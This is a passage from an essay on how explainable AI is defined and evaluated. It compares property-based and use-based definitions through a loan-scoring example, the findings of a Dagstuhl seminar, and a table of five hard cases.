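- A model's output is *explainable* if there is an explanation of it under one of the traditional philosophical accounts, such as Hempel's. Nobody has to understand the explanation.
- It is *interpretable* if somebody can turn that explanation into another one that is more understandable to its user.

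Erasmus and colleagues illustrate their view with an 18-layer neural network that assesses breast density from mammograms. One can explain any of its classifications by listing all its weights and the numbers that represent the image, then deducing the result. The list is enormous, but its length doesn't make the deduction invalid. They conclude that complexity can make an explanation worse but can never stop it from being an explanation. In their view, people who complain that complex models aren't explainable should instead complain that the explanations are hard to understand.

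They also reply to people who think an explanation must produce understanding. Even if understanding something requires having an explanation of it, they argue, an explanation that nobody understands could still be an explanation. That's correct, but it answers only people who base their view on the claim that understanding requires explanation. Wilkenfeld makes understanding part of the definition for other reasons.

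Erasmus and colleagues class LIME and SHAP as methods of interpretation. In the loan example, the original explanation is the scoring rule together with the applicant's data, and the scores −2 and −6 are an attempt to make it more understandable. The attempt fails for anyone who can multiply, because the rule was easier to use. Erasmus and colleagues also allow an interpretation to approximate the original explanation, so here too there is a question of how accurate it must be.

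Their vocabulary is clear and would prevent many arguments. But they accept that it makes every neural network explainable, so a hospital could no longer use the word to choose which one to buy. The hospital would have to ask for an interpretable model instead, and the dispute about readers, tasks and tests would continue over the word "interpretable".

### What the reader is supposed to understand

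Applying a joint definition requires choosing measures of correctness and use, and there are many. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Timo Speith presented preliminary results there from a review of 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI.

Many of the 250 overlap or are synonyms, so there are fewer distinct ideas. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) grouped the measures it found into 41 kinds, but also found no consensus on when to use each. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which compares eleven surveys, researchers use the same name for different measures and different names for the same property, so two developers could both report that their explanations are faithful and mean different things.

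Speith also argued that researchers should distinguish between understanding the explanation, the output and the model. The loan applicant might face a question about each:

- **The explanation:** What does −6 mean?
- **The output:** Why did the lender reject this application?
- **The model:** What would the lender decide about somebody with an income of 7 and 4 missed payments?

An applicant could answer the question about −6 but not the one about the model, while an employee who knows the scoring rule but has never heard of SHAP could answer only the one about the model. Kim's test is officially about the output, because the audience has to understand that x happened because of y, but its what-if questions test knowledge of the model.

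The seminar's definition of actual understanding combines a user's grasp of "the model, its inputs, outputs, and explanations" in one measure, so a tester who followed it could still mix up the things Speith wanted to separate. Speith, Crook and colleagues have proposed a more detailed alternative, which Stumpf and colleagues describe as six levels of skills that experiments can test.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking that an explanation is faithful before testing it on people. This is sensible, since there's little point in paying volunteers to read letters with the scores swapped. But the lender should find out what applicants want to know before either step, because otherwise it may verify an explanation that answers none of their questions.

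### The definitions compared on five hard cases

The table shows whether each definition would count a system as explainable on the strength of one explanation. The cases are:

- **Unusable attribution:** the lender sends the correct scores −2 and −6 to an applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval.
- **Random heatmap:** randomly chosen highlights help people judge hotel reviews.
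- **Hyper-complex description:** somebody provides a true record of all of a neural network's calculations.
- **Lucky reader:** an applicant who has received only −2 and −6 guesses the answers to all six what-if questions correctly.
- **Untested explanation:** the lender prints its scoring rule, but nobody has tested whether applicants can use it.

The property-based definition in the table requires correctness, and the bottom row is Kim's test, applied to human readers.

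| Definition | Unusable attribution | Random heatmap | Hyper-complex description | Lucky reader | Untested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrated use | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Possible use | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Both conditions | No | No | No | No | Disputed |

Supporters of use-based definitions disagree about whether the random heatmap meets the use requirement because they differ on the task and the comparison. It does if the task is to judge reviews and the comparison is with people who saw only the model's verdict. People have already used it this way, so it passes whether the definition requires demonstrated use or only possible use. It fails if an explanation has to do better than a placebo, because it is a placebo. It would also fail if the task were to predict how the model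 would classify an edited review.

A property-based definition includes the hyper-complex description if it requires only correctness, but not if it also requires brevity. A definition based on possible use excludes the description if the readers must be human, but may include it if AI systems, or beings with far better memories, count as readers.

The lucky reader is a problem for demonstrated use if one success counts as a demonstration. If 640 applicants answered by tossing coins, about 10 would get all six questions right, and the lender could present any of them as proof that its letter works. If the definition requires a group of readers to do better than a similar group without the letter, one lucky reader almost never affects the result. Possible use excludes this case more directly, because a correct guess doesn't show that anyone could find the answers in the letter.

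The untested scoring rule does not count as explainable under the demonstrated-use definition if testing is part of that definition. People who think testing only confirms explainability hold the possible-use definition, plus a rule about when someone may claim that a system is explainable.

Kim's test has the same ambiguity. Its no-luck condition requires that the reader's ability not be a matter of luck, and Kim adds that testers must verify the ability with further questions. The untested rule fails if this verification is part of the condition, but if verification only shows whether the condition holds, the rule passes for every applicant who can do the arithmetic. The second reading is more plausible, since applicants who can multiply by 3 could do so before anyone tested them.
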